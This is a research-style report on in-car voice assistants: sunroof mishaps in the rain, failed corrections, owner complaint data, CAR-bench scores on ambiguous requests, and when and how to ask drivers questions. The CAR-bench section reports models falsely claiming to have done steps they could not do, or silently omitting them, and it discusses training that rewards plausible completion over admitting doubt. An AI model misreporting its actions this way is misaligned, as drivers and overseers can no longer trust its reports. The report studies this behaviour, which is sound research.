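Errors made these interactions longer, and drivers often looked away from the road while sorting them out. Jenness and colleagues then varied recognition accuracy in two laboratory experiments with 48 people each. When recognition was worse, people looked away more but responded faster in the vibration version of the detection response task. By that test alone, the less accurate system would seem less distracting. People may have responded faster because checking a screen takes less thought than talking.

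A spoken question mostly adds cognitive load, whereas a wrong guess tends to make the driver look at the screen, which is more clearly linked to crashes. Guessing to avoid a six-second exchange may therefore be worse than asking if mistakes are common and the driver has to look at a display to find them.

### When the correction fails for the same reason

A spoken correction depends on the same equipment as the original request. The microphones have to pick it up, the software has to recognise and interpret it, and the car has to carry it out. If a fault at one of these stages caused the first mistake, it can also block the correction.

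The driver in the rain on Hainan was in this position. According to 黄, the driver told his passenger that the system had opened the sunroof by itself, so his shouts of "close the sunroof" were an attempt to correct it. The open roof made this harder because it let in wind and rain that drowned out his voice. Engineers at several carmakers told 黄 that voice assistants commonly respond slowly or not at all in heavy rain. The engineer who explained the noise problem added that mobile connections can become unreliable too.

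Repeating a command therefore helps less than the assistant's usual accuracy would suggest. If an assistant misses one command in 20 and the misses are independent, it will miss two in a row only once in 400 times. In a downpour, the same noise affects both attempts, so a command that fails once is likely to fail again. Even if the attempts were independent, Sokol's weaker system would fail three times in a row about a third of the time with children arguing in the car.

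A second sunroof video shows an immediate correction failing. ETTV's *智慧電車反應慢 乘客誤喊「開天窗」淋成落湯雞* (2026) describes a family in a Li Auto car on a motorway in heavy rain. The front passenger meant to ask for the sunshade but said "open the sunroof", then immediately added "no, no, close the sunroof". The roof opened anyway, and the assistant did not respond to further commands while three people got soaked. The passenger misspoke, but an assistant that acts at once will carry out a mistaken command as readily as it acts on its own wrong guess.

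Both roofs eventually had to be closed by hand, though the Li Auto passenger, when told this was possible, said they didn't know how. 白 (2026) writes in the Beijing News commentary *车载语音系统智能化，不该“听不懂人话”* that the driver of the Hainan car used a physical button, but ETTV, describing what appears to be the same car, reports that it had no such button.

An assistant can hear a request and still fail to carry it out. When the Lynk & Co driver asked the assistant to turn the headlights back on, it answered, so it had presumably heard the request, but the lights stayed off.

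Drivers can correct a wrong guess by voice more reliably when the assistant misjudged their meaning than when it misheard their words. If it chose the wrong Springfield on a quiet road, for example, it heard the name correctly and will probably also hear "No, Missouri".

### How often owners complain

*New-Energy Vehicle Quality Problems in China Stall, But Nearly 70% Are Design-Related* (2026), by the market research firm J.D. Power, reports a survey of 21,177 people who had bought electric or plug-in hybrid cars two to six months earlier. They reported 231 problems per 100 vehicles, 5 more than in 2025. The infotainment system, which includes voice control, accounted for 14.3 per cent of the problems, or about 33 per 100 vehicles.

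That figure also includes touchscreen and Bluetooth faults, and the company gives no separate number for voice. It reports that voice recognition had "improved significantly" while unresponsive touchscreens had become a more prominent complaint. This is more favourable than 黄's article, which lists the voice problems owners still had, but both can be right because voice recognition can improve and still annoy people.

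In new petrol cars, by contrast, problems with infotainment as a whole had risen by 5.7 per 100 vehicles since 2024, according to J.D. Power's *Chinese Domestic Brands Prevail in Initial Quality Study for the First Time* (2026), which lists voice interaction among the things international brands should improve. J.D. Power's *Vehicle Dependability in China Shows Modest Improvement* (2026) reports that infotainment was the largest category of problems in cars one to four years old, at 15.9 per cent of the total.

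None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody counted the requests. Thirty-three problems per 100 cars could come from a few thousand spoken commands or from millions. The published figures also don't separate cases where the assistant failed to respond, as on Hainan, from cases where it misunderstood the driver.

Complaints leave out some mistakes. An owner can't report a wrong guess that went unnoticed, and may not report one that they blamed on their own pronunciation. Owners who have stopped using voice control have no new mistakes to report. Complaints also depend on owners' expectations. Among buyers of electric and hybrid cars, those born since 2000 reported 259 problems per 100 vehicles, 12 per cent above the average, which may be partly because they expect more from the software.

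### Making corrections easier

Designers can reduce the harm from a wrong guess by letting the driver undo it by voice, providing a fixed button, waiting briefly before acting, or announcing the action. Each method works for only some mistakes.

| Design | Wrong Springfield | Message to the wrong Anna | Sunroof opened in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo by voice | Works once the driver has noticed | Too late | Likely to fail in the noise |
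| Fixed button | Works once the driver has noticed | Too late | Works if the button bypasses the assistant |
| Delay before acting | Little help by itself | Works if the driver knows which Anna it chose | Works if the assistant keeps listening |
| Act and announce | Helps the driver notice | Too late without a delay | Adds nothing, since the rain is obvious |

Undoing by voice lets the driver keep both hands on the wheel. To avoid the trouble that Jenness's drivers had, the car should accept a few fixed words such as "undo" at any moment, including while the assistant is speaking, and recognise them without a mobile connection. It should also record the previous settings, so that saying "undo" after a command such as "turn off all the lights" turns back on only the lamps that were on before. "Undo" is ambiguous if the assistant has just changed both the route and the music.

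A button works in any amount of noise, but only if its signal doesn't pass through the software that has failed. Its position also matters. The button in Kun's experiment was on the centre console, so drivers had to take a hand off the wheel, and using it made their lane keeping worse when the system was making the most mistakes. Kun and colleagues expected a button on the steering wheel to interfere less but had not yet tested one. Drivers also need to have used the button before they have to use it in a hurry, as the Li Auto passenger discovered.

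A delay suits actions that are hard to reverse and not urgent. Two seconds would have been enough for the correction "no, no, close the sunroof" to take effect. A text message can wait ten seconds, but the assistant should clear a misted windscreen at once when told to. The delay is useful only if the driver knows what is about to happen, so the assistant should first announce the action, for example "Texting Anna Schmidt".

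Even then, the message goes to the wrong Anna if the driver is busy and misses the announcement. Asking for confirmation is safer because the assistant sends nothing until the driver says yes. Some drivers in Jenness's study liked being asked before the system placed a call, since they didn't have to end calls to the wrong number. For private messages, avoiding the wrong recipient is a stronger reason to ask than any figure on recognition accuracy.

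Announcing an action that can be undone helps only if drivers object when it is wrong. Skantze's users usually didn't object, even though they were sitting at a computer with nothing else to attend to. The assistant also has to say what it did. One driver told ETTV that the assistant sometimes said "no problem" unexpectedly while he was chatting with other people in the car, so he couldn't tell how it had interpreted his words.

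Nobody knows how often in-car assistants guess wrongly on the road. A carmaker can use its records to count how often drivers say "no" or reverse an action within a minute, but it can't tell a correct guess from a mistake that the driver missed or put up with. To count those mistakes, researchers would have to record ordinary drives and ask people afterwards what they had meant, as Misu and colleagues did for questions about buildings. The recordings could also show how long drivers took to notice a wrong guess and where they were looking while they fixed it.

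## Whether language models recognise when to ask

An assistant has to notice that a request is ambiguous before it can decide whether to ask or guess. In assistants such as Gemini, a language model has to do this. In recent tests, models often handled an ambiguous request well on one try and badly on the next. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested two models three times on each of 56 ambiguous in-car tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 39 per cent of the tasks right on all three tries, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got 48 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 73.5 per cent on tasks where it had to admit that the car couldn't do something. Models released since then may score higher.

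The tasks come from CAR-bench, which researchers at BMW and the University of Augsburg published in January 2026. The benchmark is stricter than it first looks, so its scores need some explanation.

### How CAR-bench works

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) describes a simulated car with 58 tools. The assistant can use 27 of them to change something, such as the fan speed, and 29 to look something up, such as the weather or the driver's stored preferences. The other two do neither. The assistant must also follow 19 rules, one of which requires it to check the weather before opening the sunroof.

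A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays the driver. It has a script and a persona (an age, a way of speaking and some familiarity with cars), and it gives details only when the assistant asks for them. CAR-bench originally had 100 ordinary tasks, 90 impossible ones and 50 ambiguous ones, which it calls *disambiguation* tasks. The number of disambiguation tasks later rose to 56.

For ambiguous requests, the assistant has to work through possible sources of an answer in a fixed order:

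1. the 19 rules;
2. what the driver explicitly asked for;
3. the driver's stored preferences;
4. default settings, such as taking the fastest route;
5. the context, for instance that only one window is open when the driver says "close the window";
6. a question to the driver.

If two or more valid options remain after the fifth step, the assistant must ask the driver, even if one is much more likely than the others. The assistant fails if it asks the driver to choose something it could have looked up, but it may ask the driver to confirm an option it has already found.

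The following table shows one task of each kind, with a reply that failed. Kirmayr and colleagues use the sunroof for three of them.

| Kind of task | Request | Correct response | What the failing assistant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Open the sunroof halfway | Check the weather, open the sunshade, then open the roof to 50% | Skipped the weather check |
| Impossible, because the sunshade control is missing | Open the sunroof to 50% | Explain that it can't open the sunshade, so the roof has to stay shut | Opened the roof and claimed to have opened the sunshade |
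| Ambiguous, with the answer on file | Open the sunroof, with no amount given | Find the driver's stored preference of 50% and use it | Opened the roof fully |
| Ambiguous, with no answer on file | Turn on the fan | Ask which level | Chose level 1 |

In the third task, the assistant found that it was raining at −9 °C and, as the rules require, asked the driver whether to open the roof anyway. When the driver said yes, it opened the roof all the way without looking up how far the driver usually wants it. In the fan task, GPT-5 did look for a stored preference, but guessed when it found none.

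The guess about the fan would do little harm. A driver who wants more air can say so, and CAR-bench's own rules set the fan to level 1 when the air conditioning comes on and the fan is off. Someone weighing the likely harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question might well prefer the guess. CAR-bench counts the guess as a failure, and it penalises a wrong change even if the assistant later corrects it, because an unexpected movement in the car could distract the driver. Its scores therefore measure how well a model follows one strict policy about asking, and a model could lose points for guesses that many drivers would welcome.

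### Right once, or right every time

Kirmayr and colleagues ran every task several times and reported two scores. *Pass@3* is the share of tasks that a model gets right at least once in three tries, and *Pass^3* is the share it gets right all three times. A model that opens the sunroof correctly in only one of three tries gets credit under Pass@3 but not under Pass^3.

In January, GPT-5.2 had the highest Pass^3 on the ambiguous tasks, at 42 per cent. Kirmayr and colleagues have since added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 46 per cent.

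| Model | Single try | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 68% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | 66% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 62% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 46% | 22% |

Chance explains only part of the drop from the 68 per cent of tasks GPT-5 got right at least once in three runs to the 36 per cent it got right every time. If it had the same 46 per cent chance of success on every task, it would get about 84 per cent right at least once and 10 per cent right all three times. The real scores are closer together, so some tasks must be reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. Out of 50 tasks, it got 18 right every time, 16 only sometimes and 16 never. The tasks it gets right only sometimes are awkward for a driver, who could get used to an assistant that always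 guesses about the fan but can't predict when an inconsistent one will guess.

More recent models haven't clearly improved on this. GPT-5.5 got 22 of 56 tasks right every time, against 21 of 50 for GPT-5.2. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes a competition entry that combined Claude Opus 4.8 with a program that checked its replies. The organisers judged it on 30 unpublished tasks, ten of which were ambiguous. It got eight of those ten right at least once and four right every time. With only ten tasks, one more success would have raised either score by ten percentage points.

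Kirmayr and colleagues read a selection of GPT-5's failures and attributed about 90 per cent of those on ambiguous tasks to *premature action*, meaning that GPT-5 went ahead before it had the information it needed. They describe GPT-5 as both guessing and questioning the driver before it had finished looking things up, but they don't report how many failures were of each kind. Some of the 90 per cent may be questions it should never have asked, so the figure doesn't show that GPT-5 asks too little.

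### Spotting ambiguity without mentioning it

A model that guesses may have missed the second reading, or it may have been able to recognise it and answered anyway. Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They gave ten models, all now old, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which people had labelled as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one test they had to answer each question, and in another they had to judge whether it was ambiguous.

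When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguity, often in 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions. But when they had to answer, they almost always did so without asking for clarification. The models that asked most often, from the Claude family, did so in only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous cases.

The gap is real, but it probably overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity. Most were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so they also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labels 70 per cent of ambiguous questions and 60 per cent of clear ones as ambiguous barely distinguishes between them. The first test also instructed models to answer, which does little to encourage clarifying questions.

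Afroze et al.'s benchmark of vehicle commands gave each model seven possible decisions, including "clarify", and rules for choosing between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "clarify" for 19 of the 20 ambiguous commands, and GPT-4o for 15. GPT-4o was also one of the ten models that Su and Cardie tested on trivia without inviting them to ask for clarification, and none of those models asked more than about one time in twenty. Commands to a car differ from trivia, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that how often a model asks depends heavily on whether its instructions present asking as a normal option. Small models did much worse with Afroze et al.'s list. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on a modest computer, chose "clarify" for only six of the 20 ambiguous commands.

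Su and Cardie also repeated the tests with passages from Wikipedia that might contain the answer. The passages made answers more accurate, but models asked even less and didn't get better at recognising ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable. An in-car assistant that searches the trip history before it replies could make the same mistake. For example, it could find one old trip to Springfield, Illinois, and assume that the driver means that town today.

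They also compared the kinds of ambiguity that models and people identified. Models too often attributed the ambiguity to several things sharing a name, as in "Navigate to Springfield", and too seldom to *scope*, meaning how much a word covers. "Turn off the lights" is largely a problem of scope, since the driver may mean one lamp, the cabin or the whole car. The comparison covers only questions that a model had already recognised as ambiguous, so it can't show whether models miss more scope problems. That would be worth testing, given what happened to the Z20.

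### When the answer is no help

A driver's reply to a clarification question may not resolve the ambiguity. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle replies to these questions. It contains 85 ambiguous requests for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity, each with a clarification question. Six types of simulated user continue every conversation, which gives 6,120 dialogues. One type answers precisely, one is vague, one gets a fact wrong, one contradicts itself, one changes the subject and one refuses to answer. After each reply, the model must either answer the request or ask again.

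The ten models they tested tended to answer too early, and they did worse as the conversations grew longer.

Luo and colleagues count asking again as generally correct for the four types of unhelpful user, and answering as correct for the precise user and the one who refuses. This is sensible for someone typing at a desk, but a driver changing lanes may only manage "sort of, I guess", and asking again at once could be the worst option. The test doesn't give the model the option to wait. It also favours asking, because answering is correct for only two of the six types of user, so a model that always asked again would do quite well.

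### Why models act too soon

The usual explanation is that training rewards models for finishing a task. In one common method, people rate a model's replies, and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. A rater who reads "Fan is on at level 1" sees a completed request, and may not know that the driver never gave a level. Kirmayr and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, argue that this kind of training favours giving a plausible result over admitting doubt. Su and Cardie similarly conclude that models learn to hide ambiguity they could have pointed out.

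Results on the impossible tasks in CAR-bench fit this account. When GPT-4.1 failed one, it often claimed to have done something it couldn't do. GPT-5 more often failed to mention a step it couldn't carry out. In ordinary tasks, GPT-5 often picked the fastest route without offering the alternatives that the rules required, apparently to move on to the rest of the task.

None of this tests the explanation directly. A proper test would train two copies of a model with different rewards and compare how often they ask. The closest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who rewarded informative questions and got a small model to ask fewer but more useful ones. So rewards can change how a model asks, though this doesn't prove they caused the original habit.

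Rewards also can't easily explain why the same model follows a rule on one try and ignores it on the next. A simpler, partial explanation may be the length of the prompt. In CAR-bench, the tool descriptions take up about 10,000 tokens and the rules about 3,000 more, and the instructions on ambiguity are a small part of that. Matveev (2026), in *Policy as Code*, argues that a model can lose track of a rule that exists only in its instructions, and that developers should put fixed rules into ordinary software instead.

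### Attempts to fix it

Letting a model reason for longer before it replies has limited benefits. With extended reasoning, the share of ambiguous tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved at least once in three attempts (Pass@3) rose from 34 to 52 per cent, but the share it solved all three times (Pass^3) stayed at 22 per cent. More reasoning does not always lead to more questions either, and in the tests of REVOIR it led to fewer.

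Other researchers changed only the software around the model. Three of them entered the CAR-bench competition, where the hidden tasks are a fairer test than the public tasks the researchers had used for development.

| Method | Ambiguous public tasks, Pass^3 | All hidden tasks, Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written guides drawn from earlier failures | 94.6% (GPT-5.5) | 70% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Fixed rules moved into code | 88% (gpt-oss-120b) | 60% (gpt-oss-120b) |
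| A program that checks each draft reply | Not reported | 53% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Wu and colleagues used the first method. One language model compares successful and failed attempts at similar tasks and writes short guides, for instance on exterior lights. The assistant then picks the guides that suit each turn of a conversation. In one task, the driver says it is dark and asks for "the beams". Without a guide, GPT-5.5 switched on the low beams, which were already on, and announced that they were on. With a guide, it checked the lamps first, concluded that the driver probably meant the high beams, and asked for confirmation before switching them on. This uses the driver's attention better than asking "High or low?" straight away, because the check had already shown that switching on the low beams would be pointless.

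The guides raised GPT-5.5's score on the ambiguous tasks from 39.3 to 94.6 per cent, but Wu and colleagues had developed them on those same tasks. The hidden tasks are better evidence, and on these the guides raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50 to 70 per cent, or from 15 tasks to 21. That is a considerable gain, but it covers all three kinds of task, and the paper gives no separate figure for the ambiguous ones.

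Matveev had the model write a short program for each request. The car functions that the program calls contain the fixed rules, so the high beams, for example, stay off while the fog lights are on, even if the model fails to apply that rule. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-120b scored 12 per cent on the ambiguous tasks in the original CAR-bench experiments. With Matveev's software, it got 88 per cent of the ambiguous public test tasks right every time.

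Some of gpt-oss-120b's improvement may come from making fewer mistakes unrelated to ambiguity, rather than from knowing better when to ask. Matveev leaves the model to interpret the driver's words, but a model fails an ambiguous task if it makes any mistake, such as failing to take the weather into account. Code that prevents these other mistakes will therefore raise the score by itself. Such mistakes also partly explain the low scores of unaided models.

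Bouchekir and colleagues encountered the limit of such methods. Their program checks each draft against the rules and sends it back for revision if it breaks one. This worked best on the impossible tasks, where code can detect that a tool is missing. On ambiguous tasks, the program can check that the assistant asked a question and got a yes, but not whether it should have asked, because that can't be determined from a record of the conversation. The researchers left that decision to another language model, which was sometimes wrong.

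Luo and colleagues split the decision into steps. Their ClarifyAgent picks out what the user has said, guesses the type of user, keeps a list of what is still unsettled, and then decides whether to ask. They report substantial improvements on their own benchmark.

### Slow replies and a patient driver

A model that looks everything up before it speaks may take too long. In the original CAR-bench experiments, GPT-5 took 22.7 seconds per step, and a single request can take several steps. A car at 100 km/h travels about 630 metres in that time per step. Claude Sonnet 4 took 5.3 seconds per step and Gemini 2.5 Flash took 1.1, but Flash got 48 per cent of the ordinary tasks right every time, compared with 66 per cent for GPT-5.

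The newer methods vary just as much in speed. Wu and colleagues' guides raised the median task time from 21.2 to 25.9 seconds, and Bouchekir and colleagues' checks took 19.2 seconds per turn. Matveev's software cut the median task time to 3.1 seconds on very fast hardware, because one program can carry out many look-ups without going back to the model. The same software took 14.1 seconds with GPT-5.5 but scored 60 per cent on the hidden tasks with either model, so a faster assistant need not be less accurate.

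All the CAR-bench scores also depend on a simulated driver, which makes mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues checked GPT-5's failures over five tries and found that the simulated driver alone caused the failures in 4 of the 50 ambiguous tasks. A perfect assistant might therefore have scored only 92 per cent.

The simulated driver's normal behaviour is a bigger limitation. It types, so nothing is misheard, and it has no road to watch. Answering a tenth question is no harder for it than answering the first. A real driver might shout "halfway!" as the sunroof slid past the middle, but the simulated driver is instructed not to correct an assistant that does the wrong thing, which removes the main advantage of acting without asking first.

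### What a stronger model can't work out

Stronger models should solve part of the problem. They should check the stored preference for the sunroof and detect that the low beams are already on. Each of these facts makes a seemingly ambiguous request clear, so the assistant doesn't have to ask the driver.

However, better inference can't make up for information the assistant doesn't have. Suppose 100 drivers in St. Louis say "navigate to Springfield", and their trip records, calendars and tones of voice give no clue to which Springfield each driver wants. If 80 mean the one in Illinois and 20 mean the one in Missouri, an assistant that guesses will be right, on average, at most 80 per cent of the time, however capable its model is.

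A better model could still help by recognising that it has reached this limit. If it estimates the chance of Illinois at 80 per cent rather than 99, it can use that figure to decide whether a question is worth interrupting the driver for.

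## Whether better timing and wording make questions safer

An assistant that has to ask a question can still choose when to ask it and how to word it. Passengers who see a junction coming often stop talking without thinking until the car is through it, while someone on the phone can't see the junction and keeps talking. An assistant has access to the car's speed, steering and route, so designers have tried to make it time its questions as a passenger would.

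### What passengers do differently

*A Multimodal In-Car Dialogue System That Tracks The Driver's Attention* (Kousidis, Kennington and colleagues, 2014) summarises studies from 2004 and 2008 in which Drews, Pasupathi and Strayer compared talking to a passenger with talking on the phone during simulated driving. Talking to a passenger did not make people drive worse, perhaps because the driver and passenger could both see the road and sometimes talked about the traffic. Passengers also found ways to spare the driver from having to follow the conversation in difficult situations.

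Passengers differ from phone partners in other ways too, so these comparisons can't show that timing is what matters. *Driving while conversing* describes an experiment that comes closer, using a mobile phone modified to give warning tones. Conversations on this phone resembled those with passengers, and the drivers using it drove nearly as well as those who weren't talking. This suggests that a voice from outside the car can do little harm if it stops at the right times, which is encouraging for designers of assistants.

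Other evidence is less favourable to passengers. Rivardo, Pacella and Klein (2008), in *Simulated Driving Performance is Worse with a Passenger*, found that people drove worst with an ordinary passenger. With a "blind" passenger, who stood in for a caller, people drove no worse than with no passenger. Rivardo and colleagues suspect that the topic, holidays, and the participants' casual attitude affected the result. The Utah ratings also put talking to a passenger level with a hands-free call. Passengers can see the road, but they don't always stop talking when the driver needs to concentrate.

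### An assistant that stops talking

Kousidis and colleagues built an assistant that does stop. Seventeen people drove along a simulated five-lane road, where a gate occasionally showed a green light over one lane. The driver had ten seconds to reach that lane while speeding up from 40 to 60 km/h, and returned to the middle lane after a tone. On some stretches, a voice read out a calendar entry giving the day, time, activity, place and companion. Three seconds after it finished, another voice asked whether one of these details was right, and the driver pressed a button for true or false.

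In half of the trials that combined speech with a lane change, the voice stopped when the gate came into view and resumed once the car was back in the middle lane. In the other half it kept talking.

| Condition | Lane changes failed | Memory questions failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change without speech | 5.4% | – |
| Speech without a lane change | – | 6.1% |
| Both, with speech that paused | 5.2% | 9.3% |
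| Both, with speech that continued | 8.3% | 15.7% |

Pausing significantly improved both driving and memory, although the driving result is based on few failures (9 in 174 lane changes with pauses and 15 in 180 without). The assistant's timing was perfect because the simulator signalled when each gate appeared. The drivers answered when the road was quiet, so the experiment measured the harm of listening during a manoeuvre, but not of answering a question during one.

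Most participants nevertheless preferred the voice that kept talking, because they found the pauses a hindrance. A carmaker that relied on customer ratings might therefore drop the safer design.

Some participants wanted more control, so in a second experiment ten people could make the voice continue by nodding or by saying "okay" or "weiter" (German for "continue"). Nine of the ten preferred this version. Participants ended more than half of the pauses with a word or a nod, and having this control made no significant difference to their driving or memory overall.

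But drivers didn't always choose a good moment. When speech resumed about three seconds into the pause, while they were still steering and accelerating, they failed nearly 19 per cent of lane changes. When it resumed after about five seconds, they only had to hold their speed and wait for the tone, and they failed none. Drivers had probably asked for the early resumptions, since the assistant waited by default until the lane change was over. The figures for each second come from small numbers of trials, but they suggest that drivers can say "okay" before they are ready.

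### Picking up where the conversation stopped

A driver who has just dealt with a difficult junction may not remember what the assistant was asking about. According to memory research cited in *Souffleur* (2026), a paper on a display for voice conversations, an unfinished goal fades while a person attends to something else, and a cue helps to bring it back. People also resume the task faster if they were warned before the interruption and could rehearse the goal.

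People in cars adjust such cues to the length of the interruption. In *Now, where was I?* (Villing, 2010), eight people drove in pairs while interviewing each other, and swapped seats after half an hour. The passenger had the interview questions and the route, so the pair kept having to break off the interview to talk about directions. Villing compared the words people used to return to an unfinished topic with the last thing said before the interruption.

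After an interruption of up to four speaking turns, people usually resumed their earlier topic without repeating anything, often after a small signal such as "alright" or an audible breath. After ten turns or more, they nearly always repeated some of the earlier words, sometimes only one or two. In one case, the driver interrupted a discussion of the band Wolfmother to ask for directions, and 13 turns later the passenger returned to the topic by laughing and saying "Wolfmother".

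When the assistant resumes a postponed question about Springfield, "Illinois or Missouri?" should therefore be enough after a brief pause. After a longer one, it should name the city again ("Springfield: Illinois or Missouri?") but need not repeat the whole request. Villing reports that dialogue systems commonly returned to the top menu when a driver hadn't answered, which made the driver start again. The assistant should also remember the last few things said, because a driver may return to the subject with a fragment such as "the Missouri one".

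Villing counted turns of conversation rather than seconds, and the pairs rarely fell silent. A driver who has spent a minute silently driving through roadworks may need more of a reminder than one who has spent it discussing directions. Four turns is only a rough guide because the study had just eight participants.

In the same recordings, passengers never resumed the interview while both the driver's reactions and the handling of the car indicated high load from driving, but drivers sometimes did. Villing suggests leaving it to the driver to resume at such times. The failed lane changes in Kousidis's second experiment are a reason to be cautious about this, at least when resuming means listening to a long message.

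### Recognising a busy driver

To choose a good moment, the assistant first needs to estimate how busy the driver is. The simplest evidence comes from the car itself. In *Is Now A Good Time?* (Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues, 2019), 63 people drove for about 50 minutes on motorways, suburban streets and city streets. Every 30 to 120 seconds, a recorded voice asked whether it was a good time to receive information that wasn't urgent. Across 2,734 responses, drivers tended to accept when they were stationary or driving straight at a constant speed, and to refuse when they were mid-manoeuvre or had gone off the route.

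Data on speed, steering and navigation can identify many of these moments without a camera. Other refusals depended on what was happening around the car, which is harder to detect. The drivers also judged their own availability, and Semmens and colleagues did not set out to show that the drivers drove more safely when they said yes.

Maps also show what comes next. If an exchange takes six seconds, the road has to stay quiet for all six. A car on a straight road four seconds from a roundabout would pass a test based on its current speed and steering, but that would be a bad time to ask. Asking at a red light has the same problem if the light turns green halfway through the question.

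Cameras may detect a preoccupied driver on a quiet road, but they make many mistakes. *EyeCue* (Zhang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) combined video of the road with a record of where the driver was looking. It classified drivers as attentive or lost in thought with 74.38 per cent accuracy, more than seven percentage points better than any of 11 alternatives. Accuracy stayed above 70 per cent across different roads, weather and times of day.

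About one judgment in four is still wrong, and in ordinary driving most of the alarms could be false. If drivers are lost in thought at 10 of every 100 moments, and the system is equally accurate whether or not they are, it would correctly flag about 7 of the 10 but also wrongly flag about 23 of the other 90. An assistant that postponed its questions at every alarm would wait unnecessarily three times out of four.

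Zhang and colleagues define cognitive distraction as attention to thoughts unrelated to driving, so a driver concentrating hard on a gap in the traffic counts as attentive. That driver still shouldn't have to choose between two towns at that moment, so the assistant needs to know more than whether the driver is distracted.

In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the load of a task from the eyes, the face and body signals such as heart activity, using 96 sessions from a driving simulator, a memory test and two video games. With all the signals combined, a model ranked a random sample from a harder version of a task above one from an easier version up to 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Eye tracking alone reached 83% and the body signals alone 62%, so a car might lose little accuracy by doing without sensors on the driver's skin.

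Such a model may fail in a new setting. When Oppelt and colleagues left an activity out of the training data and tested the model on it, the model sometimes failed completely. A carmaker therefore could not assume that a model trained in a simulator would work on the road.

Even an accurate estimate of a driver's cognitive load doesn't show what is causing it. Villing (2009), in *Dialogue behaviour under high cognitive load*, distinguishes load caused by driving from load caused by the conversation. If traffic is the cause, the assistant should be quiet. If the driver is struggling with a complicated question, the assistant should simplify the question, because a pause doesn't help.

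Villing proposes distinguishing strain caused by driving from strain caused by the conversation by combining signs in the driver's speech with signs in how they handle the car. If both show strain, driving is the likely cause, and if only the speech does, the conversation is. The recorded drives give the proposal some support, since drivers paused longest when both their reaction test and the car indicated high load. But Villing had not yet built the part that detects strain in speech, so the error rate of the combined method is unknown.

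People also differ in when they are willing to listen. Wang, Gupta and Martelaro (2025), in *Non-Emergency Notification Timing in Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people in a simulated self-driving car to rate moments as good or bad for an interruption. Some were always available, some put their other activity first, and others' availability depended on what that activity involved or on their state of mind. A single timing rule will therefore annoy some people, although the differences may be smaller among people who have to drive.

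### Questions that can't wait

Waiting works best when the answer will be just as useful later. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested this with 41 passengers in a simulated self-driving car, who sometimes used a phone during the ride. In one condition, the car announced every event immediately. In the other, the researchers had decided in advance whether it would speak immediately, wait 20 seconds or say nothing, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing.

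Participants rated the selective version as much less of an interruption, at 2.1 on a seven-point scale against 3.7. They found delayed messages, such as news of a later arrival time, about as useful as immediate ones, but rated the selective version as less useful when it said nothing. One person was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely".

Some participants found silence confusing because they couldn't tell whether the car had noticed the event. Similarly, a driver who asks for Springfield and hears nothing can't tell whether the assistant heard, and may repeat the request while the assistant is staying silent to avoid distracting them. A quick "Springfield, I'll check which one in a minute" would prevent this. It would also give the driver the advance warning that helps people resume after an interruption. However, the participants were passengers hearing announcements,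 so the study can't show how well drivers cope with knowing that a question is coming.

Some questions have a deadline. If the routes to the two Springfields split 3 km ahead, a car travelling at 100 km/h will reach the split in 108 seconds. If the driver needs 30 seconds to change lanes and the question and answer take 6, the assistant has to ask within the next 72 seconds, and traffic may stay heavy throughout that time.

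The assistant then needs a fallback, such as starting the more likely route and announcing it. In the earlier example, guessing had an expected loss of 2, and asking had a loss of 1 on a quiet road and 5 at a busy junction. If there is a 70 per cent chance of a quiet moment before the split, waiting has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2, or 1.3, which is better than guessing or asking straight away. If waiting itself adds no loss, it can't be worse than guessing now, because the assistant can still make the same guess at the deadline.

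Some clarifying questions are harder to answer after a delay. If a driver asks "What's that yellow building?" and there are two, the assistant can store the car's position and answer later. But if it waits a minute to ask whether the driver meant the one in front or the one behind, both buildings are out of sight and the driver has to remember them.

If the assistant underestimates how busy the driver is, it asks at a bad moment, but if it overestimates, it may delay a question until the deadline and then guess, although the driver could easily have answered. An unnecessary delay does little harm if the question is about a cabin lamp and more if it is about a route, so the assistant should need stronger evidence that the driver is busy before it postpones a question with a deadline.

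Drivers make up for some of the assistant's mistakes. *Souffleur* cites an on-road study in which most drivers adapted to a voice task by slowing down or by changing how much they engaged with it. This works only if the assistant accepts a late answer or no answer at all.

### Four ways to put one question

The assistant can word its question about Springfield in several ways, which differ in how much the driver has to do and what happens if the driver doesn't answer.

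| Wording | Example | What the driver has to do | If the driver says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Which Springfield?" | Recall a name and say it | No route starts |
| Two options | "Springfield, Illinois or Missouri?" | Choose one of two names | No route starts |
| Yes or no | "Springfield, Illinois?" | Say "yes", or "no" and perhaps the right name | No route starts |
| Act and announce | "Heading for Springfield, Illinois" | Nothing, unless the guess is wrong | The route continues, right or wrong |

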